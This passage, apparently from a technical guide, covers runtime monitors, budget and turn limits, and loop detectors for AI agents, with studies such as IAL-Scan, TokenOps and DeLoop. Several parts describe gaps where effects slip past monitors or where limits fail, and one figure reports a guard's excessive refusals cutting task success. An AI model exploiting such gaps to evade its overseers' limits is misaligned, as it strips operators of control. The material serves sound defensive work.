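Another reason for caution is that Sistla and colleagues refined the policy's shared rules by running them on traces from the same benchmarks they then used to report results. They set the labels for each task from its description, without using information about the planned harm, but the shared rules had no independent test. The policy could miss violations and raise more false alarms on new tasks.

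These limits matter for exempted commands such as `docker compose` and for database tests, because both take effect through other processes. Tether cannot follow those effects, and ActPlane's failures also included effects inside separate services. The command's text may still show that a container will receive access to the host's files. An operator can check the text of requests to such services and the effects of programs that act directly on files.

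*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tested a similar combination on scripted requests from an incident-response agent. One monitor checked that approval and a backup came before a repair, and the other checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. Each monitor alone let two of six unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six and allowed all 28 safe requests. Ferrando constructed the requests to exercise these rules, so the result shows that the monitors can complement each other but does not estimate their error rates in real work.

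### Refusing an operation and killing a process

ActPlane can block an operation before the kernel carries it out. The process then receives an error and can continue, so the agent may try something else. ActPlane can also kill the process, but by then the operation has already happened, so the kill prevents only what the process would have done next.

Suppose a script edits two files and then connects to a forbidden server. The table compares what remains after each kind of intervention, assuming each system detects the problem.

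| Intervention | The two edits | The connection | The script |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE denies the command | never happen | never happens | never starts |
| ActPlane blocks the connection | remain | never happens | continues after an error |
| ActPlane kills the process | remain | may already have happened | ends |
| Tether refuses the connection | disappear with the layer | never leaves the proxy | has no effect on the real files |

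Zheng, Wu and colleagues recommend killing a compromised process that might look for another route after a refusal. They prefer blocking when an honest agent has made a recoverable mistake, such as writing to the wrong directory. ActPlane's only denial in the guardscope run was a kill, so that run provides no evidence about blocking.

Tether's trial run has a similar limit for network requests. Tether can discard a command's file changes at any point, but it cannot withdraw a permitted request once the proxy has forwarded it to the outside server, even if the same command later attempts something forbidden.

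Ferrando sets out the conditions under which a monitor can guarantee that it prevents unsafe effects. Every effect must pass through a point that can hold it, the monitor must reject every unsafe effect before it is released, and the operation must stop if the monitor fails. Decisions and effects must also occur one at a time, so that each decision reflects what has happened. This last condition is hard to meet when several agents share files, because one agent can change a file while the monitor is evaluating another agent's command.

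The monitor's record should also distinguish an attempt from a completed effect. Suppose an agent tries to commit before running the tests, is refused, runs the tests successfully and tries again. A monitor that treats the first attempt as a permanent violation would refuse the second commit too, although the agent has now complied. Ferrando recommends keeping the refused attempt in the audit log but basing the next decision on completed effects.

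Unnecessary refusals can also make an agent repeat itself. Liu and colleagues gave an agent 300 ordinary tasks with up to five turns each. With no guard, it solved 65.33% of them in an average of 1.69 turns. CARE issued four refusals and left the success rate unchanged. Granite Guardian issued 529, and the agent solved only 49.33% of the tasks and took an average of 2.86 turns. Without the five-turn limit, an agent that kept getting the same mistaken refusal could retry indefinitely.

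## Limits on turns, time and spending

A bound is a fixed cap on turns, time, tokens or money that ends an agent's loop whatever the model outputs. For example, an agent that keeps retrying a refused command will stop at its turn limit, if it has one. A bound needs no detector, but an operator has to choose the number in advance, and the bound limits only the repetitions it counts.

### Why a long loop is expensive

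Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. In a typical agent loop, every model call includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt has *c* tokens and each turn adds *d* tokens of model output and tool results. The first call sends *c* tokens, the second sends *c* + *d*, and the *n*th sends *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Over *n* turns, the total number of input tokens is:

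*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

With *c* = 10,000 and *d* = 1,000, a run of 75 turns sends 3.525 million input tokens, and a run of 150 turns sends 12.675 million. Doubling the turn limit therefore multiplies the worst-case input tokens by 3.6 and more than triples the worst-case bill. Real turns vary in size. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* notes that reading a big file or running a command with long output can add thousands of tokens in one turn.

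Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated text. The provider stores its processing of the start of the prompt and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and all repeated text comes from the cache, the 75-turn run costs as much as 428,100 ordinary input tokens and the 150-turn run as much as 1,410,600. Both runs are much cheaper than without caching, but doubling the turns still multiplies the cost by 3.3.

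Context compaction changes how a run's total token use grows, because the harness replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation nears the model's context limit. If compaction kept the average call at 70,000 tokens, each further turn would add about 70,000 tokens to the total, however long the run had lasted.

Compaction also removes an accidental limit on runaway loops, because the run no longer stops when the conversation gets too long. CrewAI's *Agents*, a guide to a framework for building teams of agents, describes a default setting that summarises an overlong conversation and continues. With that setting off, the run stops with an error. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation. A record of failed attempts could be lost in the same way, leaving the agent to repeat them.

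### Turn and step limits

The table lists the documented defaults in five widely used frameworks. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, lets developers build an agent as a graph of steps. The OpenAI Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK are kits for building agents on each company's agent loop.

| Framework | Limit | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps (`recursion_limit`) | 25 | Error |
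| LangChain's classic agent executor | Steps (`max_iterations`) | 15 | The loop ends |
| LangChain's optional call limiters | Model calls or tool calls | None | Depends on the limiter |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (JavaScript) | Turns (`maxTurns`) | 10 | Error |
| CrewAI | Iterations (`max_iter`) | 20 or 25 | The agent gives its best answer |
| CrewAI | Retries after an error | 2 | Retrying ends |
| CrewAI | Execution time | None | Execution ends |
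| Claude's agent SDK | Turns (`max_turns`) | None | Error result |
| Claude's agent SDK | Money (`max_budget_usd`) | None | Error result |

Operators should set these limits explicitly, because published defaults can be unreliable. CrewAI's *Agents* gives the default iteration limit as 20, but CrewAI's *Customize Agents* gives it as 25. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* gives LangGraph's default as 25, but an environment variable can change it, according to a line of source code quoted in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*. Developers can also remove some limits, but setting the classic executor's limit to `None` could cause an infinite loop, according to LangChain's *max_iterations*.

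The frameworks also count different things. In OpenAI's *Runner*, a turn is one model call plus any tool calls that result, so ten turns can include many more than ten commands. LangGraph counts super-steps. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, so 25 steps can contain more than 25 model calls. If the model call and the tool call are separate nodes, each round of tool use takes two steps, and a limit of 25 allows 12 rounds and a final answer.

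In Claude's agent SDK, it is unclear whether the final text response counts towards the turn limit. One version of the guide counts only turns that use tools, while in another Anthropic advises developers to allow one extra turn for the response. If a program queues a message while the agent is working and the agent then reaches its limit, the SDK starts a new turn for that message and restarts the count from zero. A program that queues messages automatically therefore needs a separate limit on the whole session.

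A monitor should record why each run ended, because some frameworks return an ordinary-looking answer when a run reaches its limit. CrewAI's agent tries to give its best answer as it approaches its limit. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a handler that replaces the usual error with a message the developer chooses. The JavaScript edition describes the limit as a safety measure that raises an error. Claude's agent SDK returns a result labelled `error_max_turns`, with no final text.

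LangChain's optional *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* can cap model calls in one run or across a whole conversation, and by default it ends the run when it reaches the cap. The equivalent for tool calls, according to LangChain, defaults to "continue", so the model can keep working after its tool calls exceed the limit. An operator who wants the tool limit to stop the loop has to change that setting.

A limit that works on a developer's machine may not apply in production. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, on LangChain's forum, rkauf reported that a LangGraph limit of 100 worked locally, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. This is one user's report, and the fault made the limit stricter than intended. A similar fault could make a limit looser, so operators should test limits where the agent will run. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* illustrates an infinite loop with two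 nodes that lead only to each other. With nodes that do nothing, this graph could test a limit without paying for model calls.

### Limits on time and retries

A turn limit does not restrict how long each turn lasts or how much it costs. For example, a user wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the model sporadically called the same tool for hours, in some cases 37 hours, although each call succeeded. The user reported a charge of more than £400 for 83 model calls in one day, or almost £5 per call. The same prompt finished within seconds when the user ran it again a few minutes later.

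A second user reported repeated tool calls in almost 70% of interactions with a related model, even after the tool returned an error prohibiting duplicate calls. These are user reports, and the thread does not establish a cause. If the figures are accurate, a cap of 100 model calls would not have prevented the first user's bill, but a limit on time or money could have.

Time limits can apply to a single tool call or to the whole run. According to OpenAI, its Python SDK can raise an error when a tool exceeds its configured timeout. A tool timeout does not stop a loop of quick commands. CrewAI's execution-time limit covers a whole task. CrewAI can also limit requests per minute, which slows a loop without ending it. At ten requests per minute, a runaway loop could still make 14,400 requests in a day.

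Retry limits multiply when one retrying component calls another. Suppose an agent framework calls a function that calls a tool, and each of the three allows two retries after a first attempt. A persistent fault can then cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts, although each component appears to allow only three.

A limit on one activity may also leave another unlimited. CrewAI has an optional planning stage before an agent starts its task, and it documents a limit for planning that is separate from the task's iteration limit. If a developer turns on planning without limiting the number of attempts, the agent keeps planning until it is ready.

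### Why monthly caps act too late

A monthly spending cap limits the total bill for an account, a team or an API key (the credential a program uses to call the model). A cap that depends on delayed billing data cannot stop a runaway loop, because the provider calculates the total only after the expensive run has finished. Microsoft makes this argument about monthly caps in general, but its own comparison of gateways indicates that some keep a running total for each key and can refuse the next request.

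Even a monthly cap that is enforced immediately is a poor way to stop one run. If a team has $900 left for the month, a run that should cost $2 can spend all of it before the cap stops it. The cap then blocks every other agent using the same key, and the bill does not show which run spent the money.

Per-run accounting avoids this by giving every run an identifier and attaching it to every model call, including calls by subagents and in other processes. Before a call, the accounting software adds up what the run has spent and estimates the most that the call could cost:

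worst-case cost = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

If the two amounts together exceed the run's budget, the software shortens the permitted output or blocks the call. After a permitted call, it records the actual cost.

Microsoft built TokenOps, an open-source system that works this way, and found a serious bug in an early version. The test used a research agent that passed its findings to a summarising agent in another process. They shared a run identifier and a $2 budget for the run, but each process kept its own count of spending. The second agent's counter started at zero, so together the two could spend $4 while passing every local check.

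Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a ledger that both processes share. If the research agent has spent $1.70 and the summarising agent's first call could cost $0.40, the ledger shows that the call could exceed the $2 limit. Without a shared ledger, the possible overspending grows with the number of agents. A parent agent and five subagents that each receive a fresh $2 allowance can spend $12.

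A shared ledger can still allow overspending if two agents check it at the same moment. Suppose $0.30 remains and each agent is about to make a call that could cost $0.20. Either call fits within the budget, but together they could exceed it by $0.10. To prevent this, the ledger has to reserve the cost of the first call before it evaluates the second. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger after each call, which is faster but can let several agents act on an outdated balance. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call.

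When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps can also switch to a cheaper model and tell the agent to answer with the information it has. If the run still reaches its cap, TokenOps blocks further calls until an operator resumes the run.

In Microsoft's test of 27 trials, average spending fell from $0.068 to $0.014 per run, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. The test is small, and its measure of success does not show whether the answers were correct. An agent told to finish early could meet the budget by giving a worse answer. Microsoft says TokenOps does not judge whether spending was worthwhile.

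### How current products count a run's spending

Claude's agent SDK counts subagents' costs towards the parent run's spending limit. Since version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, reaching that limit also prevents the agent from starting more subagents and stops any running in the background. A monitor that tracks spending should read the SDK's `modelUsage` field, which includes subagents, rather than `usage`, which covers only the main agent. After a crash, the final cost fields may contain zeros, so a monitor should not treat such a run as free.

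Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes an optional dollar limit for each agent session hosted on Anthropic's platform. All of a session's parallel threads share one budget. The platform checks the budget between model calls, so a call already in progress can take spending over the limit. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent limit pauses at 53 cents.

A session can exceed its budget by up to one call per thread, and calls get larger as a loop continues. In the earlier example, the first call sends 10,000 tokens and the 150th sends 159,000. A session with ten long-running threads can therefore exceed its budget by much more than a short session with one thread.

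A session pauses when it reaches its budget, and the platform keeps the session's history and sandbox. Raising the budget resumes the work automatically, so an operator should first find out why the session spent so much.

Operators can also set a budget on a deployment, a configuration that starts sessions. The platform gives each new session the full budget instead of sharing it among them, so with a $20 budget, 100 sessions could spend about $2,000. If a scheduler keeps starting new sessions for a task that always fails, each one gets another $20. A monthly cap is a useful backstop because total spending can keep growing even though no single session exceeds its own limit by much.

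Docker's agent software can limit a whole run. According to Docker's *Budget*, operators can cap money, tokens and working time together, and every agent's use counts towards the total. The feature is off by default. Docker's sample configuration allows 100,000 tokens, a limit the earlier example would pass on its eighth turn if repeated input counts in full.

### Finding missing limits in source code

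Developers can look for missing limits before they run an agent. Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find infinite agentic loops by reading the source code of Python programs that use any of eight agent frameworks.

IAL-Scan first records the model and tool calls, the conditions that make code repeat, the data that grows with each repetition, and any exits or limits. Many agent loops do not appear as loops in the source code. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can declare that step A leads to step B and B leads back to A, and the framework performs the repetition. IAL-Scan uses framework-specific rules to translate such declarations into a common form.

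IAL-Scan builds a directed graph from these facts. The nodes represent calls, conditions and data updates, and the edges show which can lead to which. Some edges represent a retry after an error or one agent calling another. IAL-Scan then looks for paths that could repeat by finding strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where each node can reach every other. A single node with an edge back to itself also counts.

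IAL-Scan keeps a group if the agent can reach it and repeating it would make costly calls or add to stored data. It discards common harmless loops, such as those that read a long list page by page. For each remaining group, it identifies what determines whether the loop continues and checks whether a limit covers the whole repeating path.

A turn limit inside an agent does not stop a loop that repeatedly calls the agent. If an evaluator keeps rejecting the agent's answers and calling it again, a ten-turn limit inside the agent restarts with each call, so it does not limit how many times the evaluator can call the agent. IAL-Scan also does not count an exit as a limit if the exit depends on the model's output.

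In the last stage, a language model (GPT-5.5 in Hou and colleagues' work) reviews ambiguous cases and can remove findings but not add them.

### A retry loop with no limit

One confirmed failure came from LiteRAG, a project whose planner asks a model for a plan until it receives one it can use. The following simplified version shows the structure:

```
success = False
while not success:
    while not success:
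        try:
            plan = parse(ask_model_for_plan())
            success = True
        except ParseError:
            pass
    if plan is rejected:
        success = False
```

If the program cannot parse the model's plan, the inner loop ignores the error and calls the model again. If the plan parses but fails a later check, the outer loop sets `success` back to false and returns to the same model call.

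In IAL-Scan's graph, the model call leads to parsing, and a parsing error leads back to the model call. A rejected plan also leads back to it, by a longer route. These nodes form one strongly connected component that contains a costly call. Both exits depend on the model's output, and the code has no retry cap, timeout or token budget, so IAL-Scan reports the path.

A single limit on model calls, counted from before both loops start, would stop either loop from running indefinitely. Limiting only the inner loop to five attempts would not, because a model that always produced well-formed but unacceptable plans would pass the inner loop on its first attempt each time, and the outer loop would keep repeating.

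Hou and colleagues found a similar loop in an NVIDIA assistant. When the model returns an empty response, the program adds a message asking for a real one and tries again. Every retry lengthens the conversation, so token use grows according to the earlier formula.

### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories containing 33.4 million lines of Python, and it reported 74 possible failures. Two of the researchers inspected each case independently, resolved any disagreements, and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. These are faults in code, and the count does not show how many caused loops that ran up bills in use.

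| Failure pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Message that re-enters the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Loop through a runner, delegation or evaluator | 5 | 4 |

LangGraph accounted for 23 failures and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, for 22. LangGraph had these failures even though it has a default step limit and IAL-Scan accepts framework defaults as valid bounds. One possible reason is that a loop inside a single node uses only one step, however many times it repeats.

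In the six false positives, the repeating path was real, but a limit covered it that IAL-Scan did not detect, such as a fallback counter outside the loop or a framework's default of three iterations.

Hou and colleagues also removed one part of IAL-Scan at a time to measure its contribution, using the 264 projects in which the full system had found candidates.

| Version | Candidates before model review | Final reports | Confirmed failures | False positives |
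|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| No framework rules | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| No check for agent-related actions | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| No check of limits | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| No filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| No model review | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The framework rules and the model review clearly reduce false positives. The evidence for the check of limits, the method's central idea, is much weaker. When Hou and colleagues ran the unchanged full system three times, it found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The third run produced 70 reports with 60 confirmed failures, the same result as the version with no check of limits. The language model also looks for limits during its review, which may make much of the separate check redundant.

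The headline precision of 91.9% was from the best of the three runs, and the third had 85.7%. The choice of reviewer model matters even more. With GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer, the system made 136 reports and found only 41 of the 68 failures.

### What the precision figure leaves out

A detector's precision gives little information about the loops it misses. To look for missed loops, Hou and colleagues reviewed reports from two simpler methods, a coding agent and a language model that read files one by one. Among 239 locations that IAL-Scan had not reported, they confirmed seven further failures.

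The paper's comparison table omits these seven. It lists no missed failures for IAL-Scan because it counts only the 68 that IAL-Scan had already found. Adding the seven gives at least 75 failures, of which IAL-Scan found 90.7%. Its true detection rate could be much lower, because the search for missed loops covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, and neither simpler method examined every file in them. The other 6,285 projects were not checked for missed loops.

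IAL-Scan also excludes agents that get stuck without a visible flaw in their code. A limit on turns or spending will end such a run, but only once the agent reaches that limit.

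## Detecting repeated tool calls

A detector that compares tool calls can often catch a stuck agent well before it reaches its turn or spending limit. It needs only the harness's record of each call, and preferably the result, and doesn't have to interpret either. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as even a single repeat of an earlier tool call with the same arguments and the same result, since the repeat adds no new information. That definition suits research measurement, but an alarm needs a higher threshold because reading a file twice is usually harmless.

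### Building the detector

The detector first puts the arguments of each call into a standard form, because a model can write the same arguments in different ways. Both of these lines request the same test run:

```
{"command": "pytest tests/test_dates.py", "timeout": 60}
{"timeout":60,"command":"pytest tests/test_dates.py"}
```

Before comparing tool calls, the detector sorts the field names in their JSON arguments and removes optional spaces, so that calls with the same arguments match. It must keep spaces inside values, because they can change what a shell command does. If the arguments are not valid JSON, the detector compares the raw text, so repeats of the same malformed call still match.

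The detector combines the tool's name and arguments and computes a hash, a short code of fixed length. Identical inputs always produce the same hash, and different inputs almost never do, so the detector can compare long calls quickly without storing their text. *loop_detection.go*, a source file from the coding agent Crush, adds a zero byte after each field before hashing. Without this separator, different combinations of name and arguments could form the same text.

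The detector can also include the result in the hash. Two hashes then match only if the agent made the same tool call and got the same result, as in Chen and colleagues' definition.

Finally, the detector looks for cycles. Let *s*ₙ be the hash of the *n*th call. In a cycle of period *p*, each call matches the one *p* places earlier, so *s*ₙ = *s*ₙ₋ₚ. A run of equal calls has period 1, an alternating pair has period 2, and three calls in rotation have period 3. For each period, the detector counts the number *m* of calls in a row that have matched the call *p* places earlier. The most recent calls then contain 1 + ⌊*m*/*p*⌋ complete rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down.

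```
longest = 5                                # longest period to test
needed  = {1: 4, 2: 3, 3: 3, 4: 3, 5: 3}   # rounds before an alarm
recent  = []                               # hashes of the latest calls
match   = {1: 0, 2: 0, 3: 0, 4: 0, 5: 0}

after each tool call:
    h = hash(tool name, standard form of arguments, cleaned result)
    alarm = none

    for p from 1 to longest:
        if recent has at least p entries and h equals the p-th from the end:
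            match[p] = match[p] + 1
        else:
            match[p] = 0
        rounds = 1 + floor(match[p] / p)
        if rounds >= needed[p] and alarm is none:
            alarm = (p, rounds)

    add h to recent, and keep only the last 5 entries
    return alarm
```

If the agent alternates between two calls, the third through sixth calls each match the call two places back. The count for period 2 is then 4, which makes three rounds, so the alarm comes at the sixth call. The code tests short periods first because a long run of identical calls also satisfies the test for every longer period.

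For each call, the detector computes one hash, which takes time proportional to the length of the arguments and result, and makes five comparisons. It stores five hashes and five counters however long the run lasts. This overhead is negligible compared with that of a model call.

The cycle test requires unbroken repetition, so one unrelated call restarts the count. Crush's code instead hashes all the calls and results in a step together and raises an alarm when one hash occurs more than five times in the last ten steps. It can detect a loop despite an occasional different step, but it misses two steps that strictly alternate, because each occurs exactly five times in the window.

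### The OpenHands and OpenRouter detectors

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, checks for five patterns. The detector is on by default and can halt the run when it finds one.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action with the same result | 4 times |
| The same action, ending in an error each time | 3 times |
| Messages from the agent without user input or meaningful progress | 3 in a row |
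| Two action-result pairs that alternate | 6 cycles |
| Errors because the conversation exceeds the model's context window | No figure given |

OpenHands lets developers change the first four thresholds. Its detector compares two actions by tool, content and "thought", the reasoning the model attaches to the call. Including the thought makes the comparison stricter, so repeated calls may not match if the model gives a different reason each time.

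OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a detector that developers can turn on for programs that reach models through OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models. The detector keeps a streak for each tool, which grows when the model repeats a call after seeing its result. With the recommended settings, it reports a streak of 2 to the developer's program, refuses the call at 3 and ends the run at 6.

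Five identical calls in one turn count as one, because the model has not yet seen a result. Calls to other tools do not interrupt a streak of identical calls, but a call to the same tool with different arguments does. The comparison covers only the arguments, not the results.

OpenRouter's detector also checks for a phrase that repeats at the end of a model's response, a response identical to the previous one, and repeated calls to tools that run on OpenRouter's own servers, such as web search. It cannot refuse these repeats because the model has already generated the text, or the search has already run, by the time the detector receives it. The detector instead takes a milder action that the developer has enabled.

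### One trace through both detectors

In the following invented trace, an agent reads the date module four times, repairs it, and then searches for a database setting. Each call is in its own turn, and the model's thought stays the same during the first four calls. Both detectors only record what they would do, so the run continues. OpenRouter does not specify whether the first call counts towards a streak, so the table counts it by assumption.

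| Call | Tool and arguments | Result | OpenHands | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read `dates.py` | file contents | – | – |
| 2 | read `dates.py` | same contents | – | report |
| 3 | read `dates.py` | same contents | – | refuse |
| 4 | read `dates.py` | same contents | stuck | refuse |
| 5 | shell `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | fails on the month | – | – |
| 6 | edit `dates.py`, first change | saved | – | – |
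| 7 | shell `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | fails on the year | – | report |
| 8 | edit `dates.py`, second change | saved | – | – |
| 9 | shell `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | passes | – | refuse |
| 10 | shell `grep -rn DB_URL .` | no output | – | – |
| 11 | shell `grep -rn DATABASE_URL .` | no output | – | – |
| 12 | shell `grep -rn DB_HOST .` | no output | – | – |

Both detectors catch the repeated reads. Calls 5 to 9 are a legitimate repair, but OpenRouter's detector counts three identical test runs because the edits between them use a different tool and don't reset the count. In a live run, it would refuse call 9, so the agent would not receive the passing test result. If the first call does not count, the detector would only report call 9 but would refuse the next test run. Coding agents often rerun the same test between edits, so this false alarm could be common. Developers can avoid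 it by exempting test commands or by having the detector report repeated test runs instead of refusing them.

Neither detector reacts to calls 10 to 12, because the search term changes each time.

The outcome is different when the agent alternates between `ls` and `git status` in the shell and gets the same two outputs each time. Every command changes the shell tool's arguments, so OpenRouter's streak keeps restarting and its detector never fires. OpenHands would detect the pattern after six cycles, which could mean six calls or twelve, because its guide does not define a cycle. If the agent alternated between two different tools instead, OpenRouter's detector would report the third call and refuse the fifth. Neither detector has a rule for three shell commands in rotation, but the test for period 3 would find the cycle at the ninth call.

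### Deciding which calls are the same

Comparing results would have prevented the false alarm at call 9. But the detector must then wait for the repeated call to finish, which matters if the call is expensive or sends something to the outside world. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* combines the two approaches. When an operator turns on its main detector, it warns after ten calls with the same arguments and refuses further ones after 20, but only if the results have also been identical. A general circuit breaker trips at 30 calls. These thresholds allow far more wasted calls than OpenRouter's, but interrupt legitimate work less often.

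Tool results often contain text that changes with each run. `pytest` ends its output with the run's duration, so the same failure can appear as `1 failed in 0.31s` and then `1 failed in 0.29s`. A detector that compares the full text treats these as different results and misses the loop. OpenClaw ignores the recorded duration, process ID and session ID when it compares shell commands, but it still compares the output, which would include the printed duration. The harness can replace such text with a fixed word before hashing. The replacement rule has to be narrow, because removing every number would hide real progress, such as a change from `3 failed` to `1 failed`.

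The arguments of a repeated call can vary, for instance if the model adds a timestamp each time. OpenRouter lets developers define a `loopKey` function for each tool that selects which arguments identify a call. Its example for a shell tool uses the command and working directory and ignores an option for detailed output. If the function fails, the detector compares all the arguments and logs a warning.

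Some tools are meant for repeated use. An agent waiting for a build may check its status every minute and receive "running" each time, so comparing results does not distinguish waiting from a runaway loop. OpenRouter lets developers exempt such a tool completely. OpenClaw has a separate test for known polling calls whose results do not change. A fully exempt tool needs a time limit, or the agent could keep checking long after the build has crashed.

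Detectors that use time windows can miss loops of slow commands. The detector in FramersAI's *Interface StuckDetectorConfig* looks for three identical outputs or errors within five minutes by default. If a test suite takes three minutes to run, three results span at least six minutes, so the detector doesn't catch the loop.

### What the detector has to remember

A detector should keep its own history, separate from the conversation that the harness sends to the model. Compaction can remove the record of a call from that conversation, which hides a repeat from any detector that reads only the conversation and can also make the model more likely to repeat the call. Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories after compaction and sampled the next action of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples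 with the record and in 48.8% without it.

OpenClaw has an extra guard that ends the run if the first three tool calls after compaction, and their results, are all identical. The guard stays on when the main detector is left off by default, but explicitly setting `enabled` to false turns off both. OpenClaw's sample configuration contains that setting, so copying the whole sample turns the guard off.

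Pauses can also interfere with detection. OpenRouter stores the streaks of repeated calls with the conversation, so they survive a pause if the program turns detection on again when it resumes. A new user message cancels a decision to stop but keeps the streaks, so an agent that returns to the same call is caught quickly. OpenHands examines only a limited number of recent events since the last user message. Restarting the count makes sense when a person gives the agent new information, but a program that automatically sends "continue" restarts it too.

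Counting tool calls separately for each agent can miss a loop that spans several agents, like the unlimited conversations between agents that Hou and colleagues found. Suppose a parent agent asks a subagent to fix the database test. The subagent runs the test twice and stops without fixing it, so the parent starts another subagent with the same request. If five subagents do this, the test runs ten times, but no agent runs it more than twice. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent in which each subagent starts with an empty message history. A detector that relied on this history would restart its count with each new subagent.

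Separate counts for each agent can miss a loop in which a parent delegates the same request to five subagents, because each subagent may make the call only once. A single count for the whole team produces false alarms, because five agents that each run `git status` once look like one agent running it five times. Operators can avoid both errors by keeping a count for each agent and treating every delegation as a call by the parent, with the request as its arguments. The parent's five identical requests then count as repeated calls.

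### Warning, refusing, pausing and stopping

Because any of these rules can raise a false alarm, a harness should start with a mild response and become stricter if the repetition continues. The mildest response that reaches the model is a warning. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, part of a Python library for building agents, sends one by default after three identical calls, with the name of the repeated tool and a request to try a different approach. A mistaken warning adds only one message and leaves the agent free to continue. OpenRouter can also run the next turn on a stronger model and then switch back, up to a set number of times per conversation.

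If the warning has no effect, the harness can refuse the repeated call and return an error that explains the refusal. This saves the resources the call would use and prevents it from changing anything again, but the model's next attempt still uses tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. They used CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks need many tool calls, and compressed the agent's history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. The blocker lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop from 57.3% to 46.7%. However, the model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8%). Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. Prompting the model to reflect when it was stuck did not help either; its success rate was 24.3%.

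Training had a much larger effect on the repetition. Chen and colleagues paired each looping call with the first later action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer that action. The share of tasks in which the model proposed repeated calls fell to 13.6%, but the success rate was still only 25.9%. These figures suggest that operators should not expect a refusal to help a stuck agent make progress. However, they come from a small model with a very short context, and larger models may respond better to warnings and refusals.

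A runtime that refuses repeated calls also needs a way to stop the run if they continue. OpenRouter's software warns developers who enable refusals without a stop, because a model could retry the refused call until some other limit ended the run.

Pausing the agent so a person can step in preserves the most work. With OpenHands' *Pause and Resume*, a program can pause the agent and continue later without losing its state. The pause takes effect between steps, so OpenHands first lets any model call in progress finish. The person should see the repeated call, the number of repeats and the latest result. If `pytest` keeps reporting a missing package, for example, the person can install it and let the agent continue with the project information it has already gathered. In an unattended run, the harness should stop the agent if nobody responds by a set deadline. Background processes keep running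 during the pause unless the operator freezes them too.

Stopping the run loses whatever exists only in the running agent, such as an unsaved conversation, the results of unfinished calls and variables set in an open shell. File edits remain, possibly half finished, so the operator should save a list of changed files along with the conversation. When OpenRouter's detector stops a run, it records an error as the result of each unfinished call, so the saved conversation stays valid for a later restart. OpenHands marks the run as `STUCK`, a final status like "finished" or "error".

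The operator must also end any processes that outlive the agent loop. In OpenHands, a separate `close()` operation cleans up the components that run the tools, but a development server or a container may need its own command. The operator should stop the harness first, then any subagents with their own harness, and then the remaining processes in the agent's control group, including background test runs and local tool servers. Docker containers, scheduled jobs and processes on other machines need separate commands.

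### Loops with changing arguments

An agent can change its arguments slightly on each call and still achieve nothing, as in the three searches at the end of the trace. Checking for identical calls doesn't detect this. OpenRouter lists the problem among its detector's limits, along with text that repeats the same idea in different words.

Looser comparisons catch some of these loops but also raise false alarms. Vstorm's library also compares calls by tool name and result, ignoring the arguments. This check would detect the three empty searches at call 12, but it could also flag three useful edits in a row if the edit tool returns "saved" each time.

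The detector in *Source code for calute.runtime.loop_detection* (Zare Chavoshi, 2025) checks for alternation by comparing only tool names, not arguments or results. An agent that alternates between editing a file and running a test therefore triggers a warning at the fifth call and a block at the seventh, even if every edit fixes another failing test. To distinguish that agent from one making pointless edits, a monitor needs evidence about progress, such as whether the number of failing tests has gone down.

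## Telling a stuck agent from one making progress

To judge whether a repeating agent is stuck, a monitor needs data on how often healthy agents repeat themselves and what changes between their attempts.

### How often ordinary runs repeat a command

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on 111 software tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark, using GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor. They then ran 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 144 runs had its own container. The researchers logged the type and timing of every tool call and sampled processor and memory use once a second.

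Retry groups appeared in 28 of the 33 Haiku runs (85%) and 108 of the 111 GLM runs (97%). GLM averaged 3.9 groups per task, and its longest had 56 consecutive retries. Retries took up 7.4% of execution time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM.

The study covers one harness and one benchmark, and nobody labelled the runs as stuck or healthy, so the run with 56 retries may well have been stuck. Retry groups also count only shell calls, so two test runs could be grouped as retries even if the agent edited a file with another tool between them. The figures show how often a simple repetition rule would fire, but not how often it would correctly identify a stuck agent.

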